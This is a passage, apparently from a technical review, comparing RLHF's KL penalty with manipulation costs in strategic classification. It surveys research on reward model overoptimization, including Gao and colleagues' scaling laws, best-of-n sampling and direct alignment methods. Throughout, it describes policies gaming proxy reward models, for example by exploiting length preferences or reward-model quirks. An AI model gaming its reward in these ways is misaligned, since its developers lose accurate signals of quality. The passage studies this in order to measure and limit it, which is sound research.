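In the example of the school with a pass mark of 70, a cost of 0.2 per point led everyone between 60 and 70 to move to exactly 70, and nobody else moved. Suppose instead that there is a KL penalty with λ = 1, acceptance is still worth 2, and half the applicants start at 70 or above. Exponential tilting then multiplies the odds of being accepted by e², or about 7.4, so 88 per cent end up accepted. The number of applicants at every score below 70 falls by 76 per cent, whether the score is 69 or 20, and the number at every score of 70 or above rises by 76 per cent. The manipulation cost leaves a gap just below the pass mark and a spike at it, but the KL penalty leaves neither, because it makes raising a score from 20 to 95 no harder than raising it from 69 to 70.

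KL also doesn't depend on how far probability moves. Suppose the reference policy gives positions 0 and 9 a probability of 0.49 each and position 10 a probability of 0.02. Moving 0.10 of probability to position 10 gives a KL of 0.126 nats whether it comes from position 0 or position 9, but the transport cost is 1.0 from position 0 and 0.1 from position 9.

### Rare and impossible responses

KL depends on how likely the reference policy was to give the response that gains probability. If three responses are at positions 0, +1 and −1, with reference probabilities of 0.98, 0.019999 and 0.000001, moving 0.10 of probability from 0 to either side has a transport cost of 0.1. The KL is 0.12 nats for the move to +1 and 1.06 nats for the move to −1, almost nine times as much, although both responses are the same distance from 0.

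Each time the reference probability of the response at −1 falls by another factor of a million, the KL rises by about 1.38 nats. If that probability is zero, the KL is infinite, and it would still be infinite if the response lay at −0.001, while the transport cost stays finite. A language model normally gives every token some probability, so an infinite KL is uncommon in training, but the penalty can be very large for a response that differs only slightly from a common one.

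KL also depends on the direction of the change. If the trained policy becomes the new reference after the move to −1, and further training restores the original probabilities, the KL for the return is only 0.105 nats, compared with 1.06 for the original move. A transport cost based on a distance is the same in both directions. This asymmetry doesn't undermine the analogy, because manipulation costs can be asymmetric too. For example, buying books costs money, but giving them away is free.

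### The amount of probability moved

The transport cost of a given move is proportional to the amount of probability moved. KL starts lower and rises faster with that amount, as the example with positions 0, 1 and 10 shows.

| Probability moved from 0 to 1 | Transport cost | KL (nats) | KL per unit moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.39 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.169 | 1.69 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.461 | 2.31 |
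| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.663 | 3.33 |

For very small moves, KL grows with the square of the amount moved, so shifting the first bit of probability adds almost no KL, and even a tiny extra reward justifies some shift. Under the transport cost, by contrast, identical Contestants either all move or all stay.

### How close KL comes to a separable cost

One part of the KL penalty does work as a cost on individual moves. A separable cost has the form max{0, c₂(x′) − c₁(x)}. If c₁ and c₂ are both λ times the surprisal under the reference policy, the cost of moving from x to x′ is

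c(x, x′) = max{0, λ·log(π_ref(x)/π_ref(x′))}.

Moving to a rarer response has a cost, but moving to a more common one does not. In the earlier example, the plain, padded and fabricated answers had reference probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. Moving from plain to padded costs 2.30λ, from padded to fabricated 2.20λ, and from plain directly to fabricated 4.50λ. The total cost is the same whether the agent moves directly or in steps, as with the books.

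The transport cost for this c is easy to find when every move goes to a response that is at least as rare. It is λ times the rise in average surprisal. The reference policy's own average surprisal is its entropy, H(π_ref), so the earlier split of KL into surprisal and entropy gives

λ·KL(π ‖ π_ref) = T_c(π_ref, π) + λ·[H(π_ref) − H(π)].

The KL penalty is a separable manipulation cost plus λ times the entropy that the policy has lost. When 0.10 of the probability moves from position 0 to position 1, the separable cost at λ = 1 is 0.458. The entropy rises by 0.289, from 0.112 to 0.401, which reduces the KL penalty to the 0.169 found above. If the policy instead always gives the fabricated answer, its entropy falls to zero, and the KL penalty of 4.61 exceeds the separable cost of 4.25.

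A separable cost assigns each response a fixed number c₂(x′), but the entropy term makes the KL penalty on a response rise as the policy gives that response more often. No single cost function on pairs of responses can reproduce this dependence on the policy.

The difference matters because much of the theory of strategic classification depends on the form of the cost. In *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification*, Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues (2021) study how many labelled examples Jury needs. In ordinary learning theory, the answer depends on the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. They define a strategic version that uses the labels people receive after they have moved. They also let people differ in whether, and how much, they want a positive label.

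For linear classifiers, if changing x by a given amount costs the same for everyone, the strategic dimension is at most one more than the number of features. If the cost of the same change can vary with x, the dimension can be infinite with only two features, and then no number of examples guarantees that Jury learns well. Separable costs also vary with x, but their strategic dimension is at most 2 for any family of classifiers, because a person's result depends on little more than c₁(x).

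If a population faced the surprisal cost, Jury would therefore have an easy learning problem but a poor set of rules to choose from. By Hardt and colleagues' theorem, she could do no better than to accept every response whose surprisal is above some threshold. People could switch between two responses with the same reference probability at no cost, so no rule could accept those who started at one and reject those who started at the other. Jury could only sort people by how rare their original response was. A similar rule works for books, where a larger collection is both more expensive and a sign of a better student, but a text's rarity is weak evidence of its quality.

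A cost based on the distance between responses would give Jury more to use in choosing a classifier, but would require more computation. Hardt and colleagues show that any cost function on a finite set is the minimum of separable cost functions, and they extend their algorithm to such minima. The extended algorithm's running time grows exponentially with the number of separable functions, which can be large for a distance.

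None of these results covers the full KL penalty, because they all assume a cost that depends only on where a person starts and ends.

### What a limit on KL implies about distance

KL ignores distance, yet a limit on KL can still limit how far probability moves. The link comes from another way of writing the Wasserstein distance. Call a function g 1-Lipschitz if its value changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. Moving a share m of the probability over a distance d can then raise the average of g by at most m·d. So the change in the average of g is never more than W₁, and for the best choice of g it equals W₁:

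W₁(π, π_ref) = max over 1-Lipschitz g of (E_π[g] − E_ref[g]),

where E_π and E_ref are averages under the two policies. Na and colleagues mention this form, although their method uses a different one.

An entropy inequality limits how much the average of any one function can change for a given KL. Suppose that g is sub-Gaussian under the reference policy with parameter σ, which means roughly that extreme values of g are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The average of g can then rise by at most σ·√(2·KL). If the same σ works for every 1-Lipschitz function, then

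W₁(π, π_ref) ≤ σ·√(2·KL(π ‖ π_ref)).

No smaller constant works in general. If π_ref is a normal distribution with standard deviation σ and π is the same distribution shifted by δ, then W₁ is δ and the KL is δ²/(2σ²), so the two sides of the inequality are equal.

In other cases, the limit is loose. If no two responses are more than D apart, σ is at most D/2. In the example with positions 0, 1 and 10, D is 10, so 0.169 nats allows an average movement of up to 2.9, while the actual movements were 0.1 and 1.0. At 0.01 nats per token, the KL reaches 2 nats after 200 tokens. The limit is then D, which no movement could exceed anyway.

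A long text can have a smaller σ than this worst case. Let the distance between two 200-token texts be the number of positions at which they differ. If the reference policy chose every token independently, σ² would be at most 200/4 = 50, and with a KL of 1.76 nats the average change would be at most about 13 tokens. But tokens in real text depend on each other. In the earlier example, the share of answers opening with "Certainly" rises from 10 to 90 per cent, which also gives a KL of 1.76 nats. If these answers differ from the others at nearly every position, the average change is about 160 tokens, so the inequality holds only with a much larger σ.

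A KL budget limits transport distance if the reference policy is sub-Gaussian, but a limit on distance does not limit KL. In the example with positions 0, +1 and −1, the transport cost of the move to −1 stays at 0.1 while the KL goes to infinity as the reference probability of −1 goes to zero. Agents penalized only for distance could all move a short way to text that the reference policy almost never produces.

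### A population with a KL cost

A KL divergence has already served as a manipulation cost in strategic classification, for people instead of language models. Conger, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Strategic Distribution Shift of Interacting Agents via Coupled Gradient Flows*, model a population whose features z have the distribution ρ, and a classifier whose loss on a person with features z is f(z). When people gain from being misclassified, the population maximizes

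E[f(z)] − λ·KL(ρ ‖ ρ̃),

where E is the average over ρ, and the reference ρ̃ is the population's initial distribution. They call the weight α, and they can add a term for people's influence on one another. They explain the KL term as the effort of manipulating features, such as a loan applicant opening or closing credit cards. With a reward model's score in place of f, this is the RLHF objective.

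When people don't influence each other, the population's best response is the tilted distribution, proportional to ρ̃·exp(f/λ). When the population responds gradually, it takes the steepest path towards a higher payoff. The length of each step is measured by W₂, the square root of the least average squared distance people must move to turn one distribution into another. Distance therefore affects the route and speed of the change, but the cost of each distribution along the way is still its KL from ρ̃.

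The later paper *Coupled Wasserstein Gradient Flows for Min-Max and Cooperative Games* (Conger, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2024) describes the same model at the level of individual agents. Each agent drifts towards features that raise its payoff and towards features that are common in the reference distribution, and it also moves at random. The drift towards common features comes from the surprisal part of the KL term and the random movement comes from the entropy part. Both effects grow with λ.

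If ρ̃ is a normal distribution with mean m and variance v, the drift towards common features moves an agent with features z at speed λ·(m − z)/v. This pulls every agent towards the population's mean, whatever features they started with. An applicant who was honestly far above average is pulled back as strongly as one who cheated to get there. Even without a classifier to respond to, agents would keep moving at random while the distribution stayed at ρ̃ and the KL stayed at zero. A manipulation cost is zero for an agent who stays put and positive for one who moves away, so the KL term is a cost to the population that can't be divided into costs for each agent.

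Conger and colleagues prove that the population and the classifier approach a unique steady state exponentially fast. When their interests conflict, this result requires a strong enough KL cost. For a normal reference, λ/v must exceed the largest curvature of f in the features. The tilting formula shows why such a condition is needed. If f grows as a·z²/2, its curvature is a, and ρ̃·exp(f/λ) has a finite total only if λ/v is greater than a. Otherwise, the gains from ever more extreme features outgrow the KL cost, and the population has no best response.

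In a simulation of a classifier with one feature, at λ = 0.1, the population's distribution started with one peak and split into two, one on each side of the classifier's threshold. A model that tracks only the average would miss this split. When the population adapted much faster than the classifier, many people crossed the threshold at once, the classifier raised it, and some of them moved back. In another run, the classifier kept its threshold at 2.2 throughout, although 1.5 would have minimized its initial loss. It did worse at first but ended with a lower loss than a classifier that kept retraining. Jury's raised pass mark works in the same way, so a designer can anticipate a population with a KL cost as well as one with a cost per move.

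The 2024 paper applies the model to Colombian census data. Households below a cutoff on a poverty index qualified for aid, and after the government released the formula in 1997, local officials misreported data to get more people under the cutoff. The distribution of scores, once roughly normal, developed a sharp drop just above it. Conger and colleagues reproduce the drop with λ = 0.1, but they chose the payoffs to make the model's steady state match the 1998 data, so the result is weak evidence for the KL cost. A cost per point would also produce a drop at the cutoff, but unlike the KL cost, it would not reduce the number of households with much higher scores.

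They also simulated 1,000 loan applicants using real application data. Applicants who didn't qualify could change two of their eleven features, their age and the number of times they had been at least 90 days late with a payment. The experiment used this pair because it gave the classifier the lowest loss of any pair. The only penalty for changing these features was the KL from the initial distribution. The KL penalizes a false age heavily only if the resulting combination of features is rare in that distribution, no matter how hard the age would be to fake.

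The KL term also has a technical purpose in these models. It smooths the population's distribution, and with a suitable reference it provides the convexity that the convergence proofs need, even when the classifier's loss doesn't provide it. Neither paper compares KL with measured costs of manipulation for real people.

### A transport cost in language model training

Na and colleagues replace RLHF's usual KL penalty with a transport cost. Their method, Wasserstein Policy Regularization, compares the trained and reference policies' next-token probabilities after each piece of text that the trained policy has written. The cost of moving probability from one token to another is the distance between their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the reference model.

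Finding the exact transport cost over a whole vocabulary at every token would take too long. Adding a small entropy term to the transport problem lets the Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm solve it by repeatedly rescaling the rows and columns of a matrix. The solution gives each token a penalty, which is how fast the transport cost would rise if the policy gave that token more probability. Training subtracts this penalty from the reward, just as it would subtract the KL penalty. In the exact problem with a distance as the cost, the transport penalties on two tokens can't differ by more than the distance between them, so "cat" and "kitten" have similar penalties, whereas the KL penalties on two tokens can differ by any amount.

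To save more time, the method uses only each token's 512 nearest neighbours and the 128 most likely tokens under each policy, and groups the rest together. Each training step takes 2.5 per cent longer than with KL. Treating tokens outside the neighbourhood as infinitely far apart brings back some of KL's all-or-nothing character.

The main experiments trained Gemma-2B, a small open model, to summarize Reddit posts and to hold helpful conversations. Besides KL, they tested five other divergences that compare probabilities token by token. They tested eight values of the penalty coefficient for each method. GPT-4 judged pairs of responses to 50 prompts, in five rounds. The table gives the share of comparisons that each method won.

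| Penalty | Summaries, against the reference model | Summaries, against KL | Dialogue, against the reference model | Dialogue, against KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.848 | – | 0.828 | – |
| Forward KL (arguments reversed) | 0.316 | 0.040 | 0.808 | 0.564 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.540 | 0.204 | 0.744 | 0.424 |
| α-divergence (α = 0.5) | 0.724 | 0.304 | 0.792 | 0.524 |
| Total variation | 0.364 | 0.052 | 0.748 | 0.376 |
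| Chi-squared | 0.904 | 0.540 | 0.796 | 0.344 |
| Wasserstein | 0.924 | 0.608 | 0.852 | 0.616 |

The Wasserstein penalty came first in every column, and its win rate of about 61 per cent against KL over 250 comparisons is unlikely to be chance. Its advantage was smaller in other experiments. It won 53 per cent against KL with the larger Gemma-7B on summaries, which is close to even, and 56 per cent with a small Qwen model on dialogue. In code generation, CodeGemma-7B solved 8.79 per cent of problems on the first attempt with the Wasserstein penalty, compared with 8.32 per cent with KL.

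It is less clear that the gains come from measuring distance. On MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks that GPT-4 also graded, the Wasserstein penalty scored 4.272 and KL scored 4.000, but the α-divergence scored 4.256 and forward KL scored 4.247, and neither takes distance into account. More rescaling steps should also make the transport cost more accurate, but the result on summaries was 33 per cent with five steps, 61 per cent with ten (the figure in the table) and 54 per cent with thirty.

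In practice, the Wasserstein and KL penalties also behaved much alike. Their correlation over training on summaries was 0.917, and the Wasserstein penalty was generally milder after scaling. They differed more on individual tokens. In one answer about fairs in Massachusetts, a switch between close variants of the same word brought a large KL penalty but a very small Wasserstein penalty, while a shift towards unrelated words brought a large Wasserstein penalty. Both penalties tracked changes in meaning only weakly when Na and colleagues compared them with BERTScore, a measure of how similar two texts are in meaning. A lower penalty should go with greater similarity, but the correlation on summaries was 0.22 for Wasserstein and 0.17 for KL, and on dialogue it was 0.17 for Wasserstein and 0.02 for KL.

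One reason may be that the costs apply to single tokens. Transport costs have no chain rule, so the token costs don't add up to the transport cost between whole responses. In the "Certainly" example, the Wasserstein penalty, like KL, covers only the change of first word, even if the rest of the answer is now completely different. Replacing KL with a transport cost on each token therefore doesn't fix the problem.

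Distance between embeddings also doesn't measure effort or honesty. A wrong date can be very close to the right one, and "safe" may be close to "unsafe", so a small change can turn a true answer into a false one. A transport penalty has the mathematical form of a manipulation cost, but the trainer still decides how much weight these distances get, so the trained model bears no cost of its own.

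## How do proxy and gold reward change as the policy moves away from the reference?

Developers penalize movement away from the reference because they expect it to do harm beyond some point. To find that point, researchers let the KL divergence grow and score the policy's responses with both the proxy and a better standard. Most later work starts from the curves in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI.

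### A model in place of the annotators

Gao and colleagues used the prompts and training method of InstructGPT, with models from the GPT-3 family. Their gold reward model was a 6-billion-parameter (6B) reward model from the InstructGPT project. It scored pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the higher-scoring one counted as preferred. This gave 100,000 comparisons, of which they kept 10 per cent for testing. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million (3M) and 3 billion parameters on the rest. The policy had 1.2 billion parameters in most runs and 6 billion in a few.

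They optimized against each proxy by best-of-n sampling and by reinforcement learning with PPO. They then shifted every model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1. The curves plot these scores against the KL distance d, the square root of the KL divergence. When a normal distribution shifts, its KL from the original grows with the square of the shift, so a score that rises linearly with the shift is a straight line on this axis.

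As d grew, the proxy reward kept climbing, while the gold reward rose, levelled off and then fell. One prompt in the paper is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12M proxy, the best of 10 responses was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. The best of 100 was an answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was an answer about a pothole, which scored 0.95 and 0.55. Scores on single prompts are erratic, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts. The gold model also gave the pothole a higher score than the sponge, although a sponge is the right answer. It is only a stand-in for human judgment, so the curves miss any harm that comes from its mistakes.

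### The fitted curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues looked for simple formulas that would describe the gold reward R, measured as a gain over the starting policy. They settled on

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy and the method. α sets the early gain, and β sets how quickly losses offset it.

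The best-of-n curve is a parabola with slope α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/2β, where the gold reward is α²/4β. The reinforcement learning curve has slope α − β − β log d, so it peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gold reward is βd. The table gives both peaks for coefficients chosen only to illustrate the formulas.

| | Best-of-n, α = 1, β = 0.25 | Reinforcement learning, α = 1, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
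| Distance at the peak | 2 | 2.72 |
| KL at the peak (nats) | 4 | 7.39 |
| Gold reward at the peak | 1 | 1.36 |
| Distance at which the gain is gone | 4 | 7.39 |
| KL at which the gain is gone (nats) | 16 | 54.6 |

Whatever the coefficients, a best-of-n policy loses its entire gain in gold reward at twice the distance where that gain peaks, or four times the KL at the peak. A reinforcement learning policy loses it at e times the peak distance, or about 7.4 times the KL at the peak.

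The reinforcement learning formula can't be right for very small movements, because its slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixes this, but Gao and colleagues found this version extrapolated much worse. They also tried a power of d, which needs an extra parameter, and the best fits had small powers that behave almost like the logarithm.

In terms of the KL divergence K = d², the best-of-n curve is

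R = α√K − βK.

On the best-of-n curve, gold reward is a gain with diminishing returns minus β per nat of KL, so the harm from extra optimization behaves like a cost proportional to KL. This is the same form as a KL-penalized objective, though Gao and colleagues do not remark on it. Under reinforcement learning, the loss term is ½β√K·log K, which grows more slowly than K, so a fixed penalty per nat would overstate the harm at large divergences.

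### The KL of best-of-n sampling

The horizontal position of a best-of-n policy comes from a formula. Rank every response the reference policy could give by its proxy reward, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single draw from the reference policy is equally likely to have any rank u. The best of n draws has a rank below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so best-of-n gives responses of rank u a probability n·u^(n−1) times that of the reference policy. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of this ratio under best-of-n, which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/n, so

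KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

At n = 1,000 this is 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91 nats, and at n = 60,000 it is 11.00 − 1.00 = 10.00 nats.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the gold reward followed the curve. This successful advance prediction is stronger evidence than a good fit to existing data, but the extrapolation was modest because increasing n 60-fold raises d only from 2.43 to 3.16.

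The formula depends only on n, so it gives best-of-n the same KL whether the reward model ranks responses well or at random. It also assumes that no two draws tie, and *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) lists it as an upper bound. In the earlier example with a plain, a padded and a fabricated answer, the best of 1,000 draws is almost always the fabricated one, and the true KL is 4.61 nats instead of the formula's 5.91. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) argues that the difference is very small for ordinary text, because any one response is so improbable that repeats are rare.

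### The size of the proxy and its training data

Gao and colleagues next held the policy at 1.2B parameters and the training data at 90,000 comparisons, and varied the proxy's size. The coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted every proxy, and only β fell as the proxy grew. If α is 1 and β falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the peak moves from a distance of 2.72 to 4.48, and the gold reward there rises from 1.36 to 1.79. With a better proxy, the policy can therefore move further from the reference before gold reward starts to fall, so a KL penalty that suits one reward model won't suit another.

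Larger proxies also helped in a different setting. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies for creative writing with judges, language models that read two stories and state which is better. The gold standard was a 32B judge trained on Reddit votes, and the score was an Elo rating, which converts the results of many pairwise comparisons into points. Judges that gave only a verdict improved a 4B policy more as they grew from 0.6B to 14B, well beyond the policy's own size. A fit over the tested sizes gives about 136 points per doubling of such a judge's size. The trend was less regular for judges that wrote out their reasoning first, and the policy trained with an 8B reasoning judge peaked slightly higher than the one trained with a 14B reasoning judge.

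The amount of preference data also mattered. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, proxies of every size did not do much better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference, but training on 8,000 different comparisons helped substantially. Above about 2,000 comparisons, more data gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimization, but α and β did not follow a clean trend. Aouad and colleagues have since proposed a trend in which the highest gold reward grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

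A proxy's accuracy on held-out comparisons may not predict how well it stands up to optimization. Gao and colleagues suspected that two proxies with the same held-out loss would stand up equally well, and found weak evidence for this. But Raychev and colleagues found that more accurate judges sometimes trained worse policies. An earlier version of their reasoning judge, saved during training, agreed with the gold labels 79.2 per cent of the time and trained a better policy than a later version that agreed 82.3 per cent of the time. Reasoning judges were also more accurate than verdict-only judges at every size, yet the verdict-only judges trained the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. That ranking depends on the gold judge, which was itself a verdict-only model. A different judge, on a small sample, preferred the verdict-only policies in 42 of 80 cases, or about half.

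Developers can also replace the proxy during training. Suppose they cover a total distance d in k equal stages and train a new reward model on fresh data before each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold reward is k times the reward for a distance of d/k, which comes to

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Retraining over k stages would raise the gold reward by β·d·log k. With α = 1, β = 0.5 and d = 2.72, four stages would raise it from 1.36 to 3.24. Gao and colleagues did not test this, and they expected the formula to fail once the stages became too short.

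### Methods without a reward model

Some training methods skip the separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, asked whether the same curves appear there. The best-known method, direct preference optimization (DPO), starts from the exponential tilting formula. If π is the optimal policy, the reward must have been

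r(y) = λ·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + a constant.

DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry model, where the constant cancels, and fits the policy directly to the annotators' choices. The policy then serves as its own reward model. For each pair, the loss depends on λ times the difference between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses. DPO applies the logistic loss to this quantity, IPO penalizes its squared distance from 1, and SLiC penalizes it only when it is below 1.

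Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using about 92,000 comparisons and seven values of λ for each of three methods. As the gold standard, GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with human ones on 256 posts. Win rates followed the familiar pattern of rising and then falling as the KL grew. Runs with a light penalty often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse. IPO reached lower divergences than the other two methods at the same λ and overoptimized less. Gemma2-2b showed the same pattern on conversation data.

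The reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a parabola in KL. But a parabola in d, the form of the best-of-n curve, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The experiment therefore supports using the square root of KL and a curve that rises and then falls, but it doesn't show which of the two formulas is better.

In these methods the loss involves only the responses in the comparison data, so λ does not penalize the policy for shifting probability to responses that nobody compared. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three responses, A, B and C. If the data contain one vote for A over B and one for B over A, a policy that always gives C has as low a loss as one that splits its probability between A and B. They then trained a small network on a single preference in an artificial decision tree, and all three methods moved a substantial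 share of probability to sequences absent from the data.

Annotators tend to favour long answers, so Rafailov and colleagues also tried a length-corrected objective on the 2.8B model. The correction changed the curve without removing the hump, and may have made the overoptimization worse. At low divergences the corrected model did worse than the standard one. They also measured how well response length alone explained the reward implied by the trained policy. Length explained more for smaller models and for smaller KL budgets. They hypothesise that a model with little capacity or a small KL budget relies on the simplest features available. If so, a tight KL budget reduces gaming overall but shifts what remains towards the easiest kind.

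### The size of the policy

Gao and colleagues optimized 1.2B and 6B policies against a 12M proxy, and again against a 3B proxy. The 6B policy started from a higher gold reward and gained less. But gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both policies, and the proxy–gold gap was nearly the same, so the larger policy did not seem to find the proxy's weaknesses sooner. Gao and colleagues suggest that a larger policy may simply model the human demonstrations more accurately, which would improve its starting point but not its search for flaws.

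*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that this result rests on two policy sizes. In direct alignment, by contrast, the 1B model of Rafailov and colleagues reached much higher divergences than the larger ones at the same λ and overoptimized almost immediately, while the 6.9B model was the most resistant. This doesn't have to contradict the earlier result, because the policy in these methods is its own reward model. A larger policy is therefore also a larger proxy, and larger proxies are known to resist overoptimization better.

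Raychev and colleagues varied policy size from 0.6B to 8B while keeping the judge fixed at 4B. Under a reasoning judge, the two smallest policies were still near their best gold scores at the end of about 460 steps, while the 4B policy peaked around step 320 and the 8B policy around step 130. Larger policies may therefore exploit the judge faster, but under a verdict-only judge they reached higher gold scores throughout the range. The study also compares policies by training step and lacks KL measurements reliable enough to show whether the 8B policy peaked at a smaller divergence or reached the same divergence sooner.

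### What the curves can say about the proxy–gold gap

The formulas describe only the gold reward, because Gao and colleagues could not find a satisfactory one for the proxy. This limits any prediction of the gap between the two. For best-of-n, the proxy reward looked roughly linear in d, but a straight line fitted poorly because the true curve bends slightly. Fits made at low divergence also underestimated the proxy reward at higher divergence. Wang and colleagues say the gap grows according to predictable functional forms, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

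It is still worth seeing what a straight line would imply. If the proxy reward were a·d, the gap under best-of-n would be

(a − α)d + βd².

Gao and colleagues explain the two parts by different mechanisms. If the proxy is the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, then the gold reward rises by a fixed fraction of any rise in the proxy. That fraction is the gold reward's variance divided by the proxy's variance, or two-thirds if the noise has half the variance of the gold reward. This accounts for the difference between a and α. Noise of this kind can't make the gold reward fall. They attribute the fall, which is the β term, mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data.

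On these assumptions there would also be a correct price for KL. A trainer who chose n to maximize a·d − λd² would stop at d = a/2λ, and the gold reward peaks at d = α/2β. The two agree when

λ = β·a/α.

If a is 1.2, with α = 1 and β = 0.25 as before, the right λ is 0.3. This would correspond to Jury's raised pass mark, a correction worked out in advance from the known response to an incentive. But Jury knows the cost function, whereas the trainer would have to estimate all three coefficients from gold labels, and one of them comes from a line that fits poorly.

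*Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, a lecture from Lambert's course on RLHF, describes a way to look for the gap between proxy and gold reward without a gold model. Researchers at Anthropic split their preference data in half and trained a 52B preference model on each half. They optimized a policy against one model, scored it with both, and plotted the scores against √KL. Where the two scores diverge, the policy has exploited quirks of the model it was trained against. The test can't detect errors that both models learned from the same kind of data.

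### The same KL buys different amounts of reward

For a given rise in reward, reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, about ten times as much by Lambert's estimate. Both the improvement and the later decline came at much larger divergences with reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues attribute this to how the methods search. Best-of-n only picks among responses sampled from the reference policy, so its KL grows roughly with log n. Each reinforcement learning step changes the policy left by the previous step, which produces the quadratic growth in KL described earlier.

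Reinforcement learning and best-of-n looked much more alike when gold reward was plotted against proxy reward, without KL. Reinforcement learning had the larger gap between proxy and gold reward at first, but then peaked at a higher gold reward than best-of-n.

Gao and colleagues conclude that KL should not be used to compare the amount of optimization across methods. Some changes to a policy raise the KL without affecting the proxy or gold reward, while a small, targeted change, such as opening a response with "Certainly", can alter the policy's behaviour a lot while adding little KL.

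A trained network therefore doesn't behave like Contestant. Contestant always takes the lowest-cost move that wins acceptance, so his cost measures how hard the classifier was to satisfy. The KL of a reinforcement learning run can be larger than the minimum needed to reach the same proxy reward, so a KL threshold found for one training method doesn't carry over to another.

### What happened when the penalty was raised

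The most direct evidence on KL as a cost comes from an experiment in which Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2B policy against a 1.2B proxy with several values of the penalty coefficient λ. With a higher λ, the KL stopped growing and the gold reward levelled off with it. But at any given KL, the gold reward was the same whatever the penalty. The penalty only affected how far the KL grew, so a trainer could have got the same gold reward by stopping an unpenalized run at that KL.

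At a given KL, the proxy reward was higher in the penalized runs, probably because the penalty discourages changes that don't raise the score. The gold reward was no higher, so the extra proxy reward only widened the gap between the two. For this reason, all the other experiments used λ = 0.

A manipulation cost like the one in Jury's game would limit gaming better, because making coaching more expensive narrows the gap between applicants' scores and their ability. A higher λ did limit gaming to the extent that it left the policy closer to the reference at the end of training. But at the same distance from the reference, the penalized policy had gamed the proxy more, because it had used its KL more efficiently.

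Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings of the training algorithm. They also could not explain why PPO's built-in penalty for moving away from a recent policy seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, repeated the gold-model design on Reddit summaries, with an 8B gold model and a 1B policy. Periodically resetting the reference to the current policy gave a higher gold reward at a given KL from the starting model than keeping the reference fixed did with any λ. So runs don't all follow the same gold–KL curve, although changing λ alone may still only move a run along a single curve.

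They also compared training with and without a KL penalty on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, using policies of three sizes. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences and judged the results. If the penalty only stopped a run early, an unpenalized run stopped at the right moment should do as well as a penalized one.

| Win rate against reference responses | 0.5B policy | 1.5B policy | 3B policy |
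|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty, with early stopping | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty, with early stopping | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |

The penalty beat early stopping at every size, by four to nine percentage points. Some of this may come from the search over coefficients, which gave the penalized runs several chances to do well. Ackermann and colleagues also used a different training algorithm, which made one update per batch of responses and lacked PPO's limit on moving away from the recent policy, so an explicit penalty had more room to help. They did not plot these runs against KL, so the results don't show whether the penalty did better by raising the gold reward at a given divergence.

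Raychev and colleagues lowered λ from 0.1 to 0.002 across runs of a version of DPO that trains on fresh responses from the current policy. The peak gold rating rose from 357 to 1,122 points as the recorded KL rose from 0.06 to 0.89 nats, although λ = 0.02 did slightly better than 0.01. They smoothed the KL values before saving them and decline to infer a frontier or a safe limit from them. Since the recorded KL stayed below one nat, these runs may all have been on the rising side of the curve, where a lighter penalty helps because the policy hasn't yet moved far enough for gold reward to fall.

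## How large can the gap between proxy and gold reward become within a KL budget?

Gao and colleagues found a formula for gold reward but not for proxy reward, so we can't predict the gap between the two from their curves. A KL budget provably limits the gap if the reference policy rarely gives responses whose proxy and gold rewards differ greatly. How much protection the budget offers depends on how rare such responses must be and on what the limit leaves out.

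### The entropy inequality

Let the proxy's error e(y) be the proxy reward of a response y minus its gold reward, shifted so that the average error under the reference policy is zero. The proxy–gold gap of a policy π is then its average error, E_π[e].

The highest possible value of E[r] − λ·KL is λ·log Z, where Z is the average of exp(r/λ) under the reference policy. That result holds for any function in place of the reward. Writing f for the function and 1/t for λ, and rearranging, gives the entropy inequality. Every policy with a KL divergence of at most K satisfies

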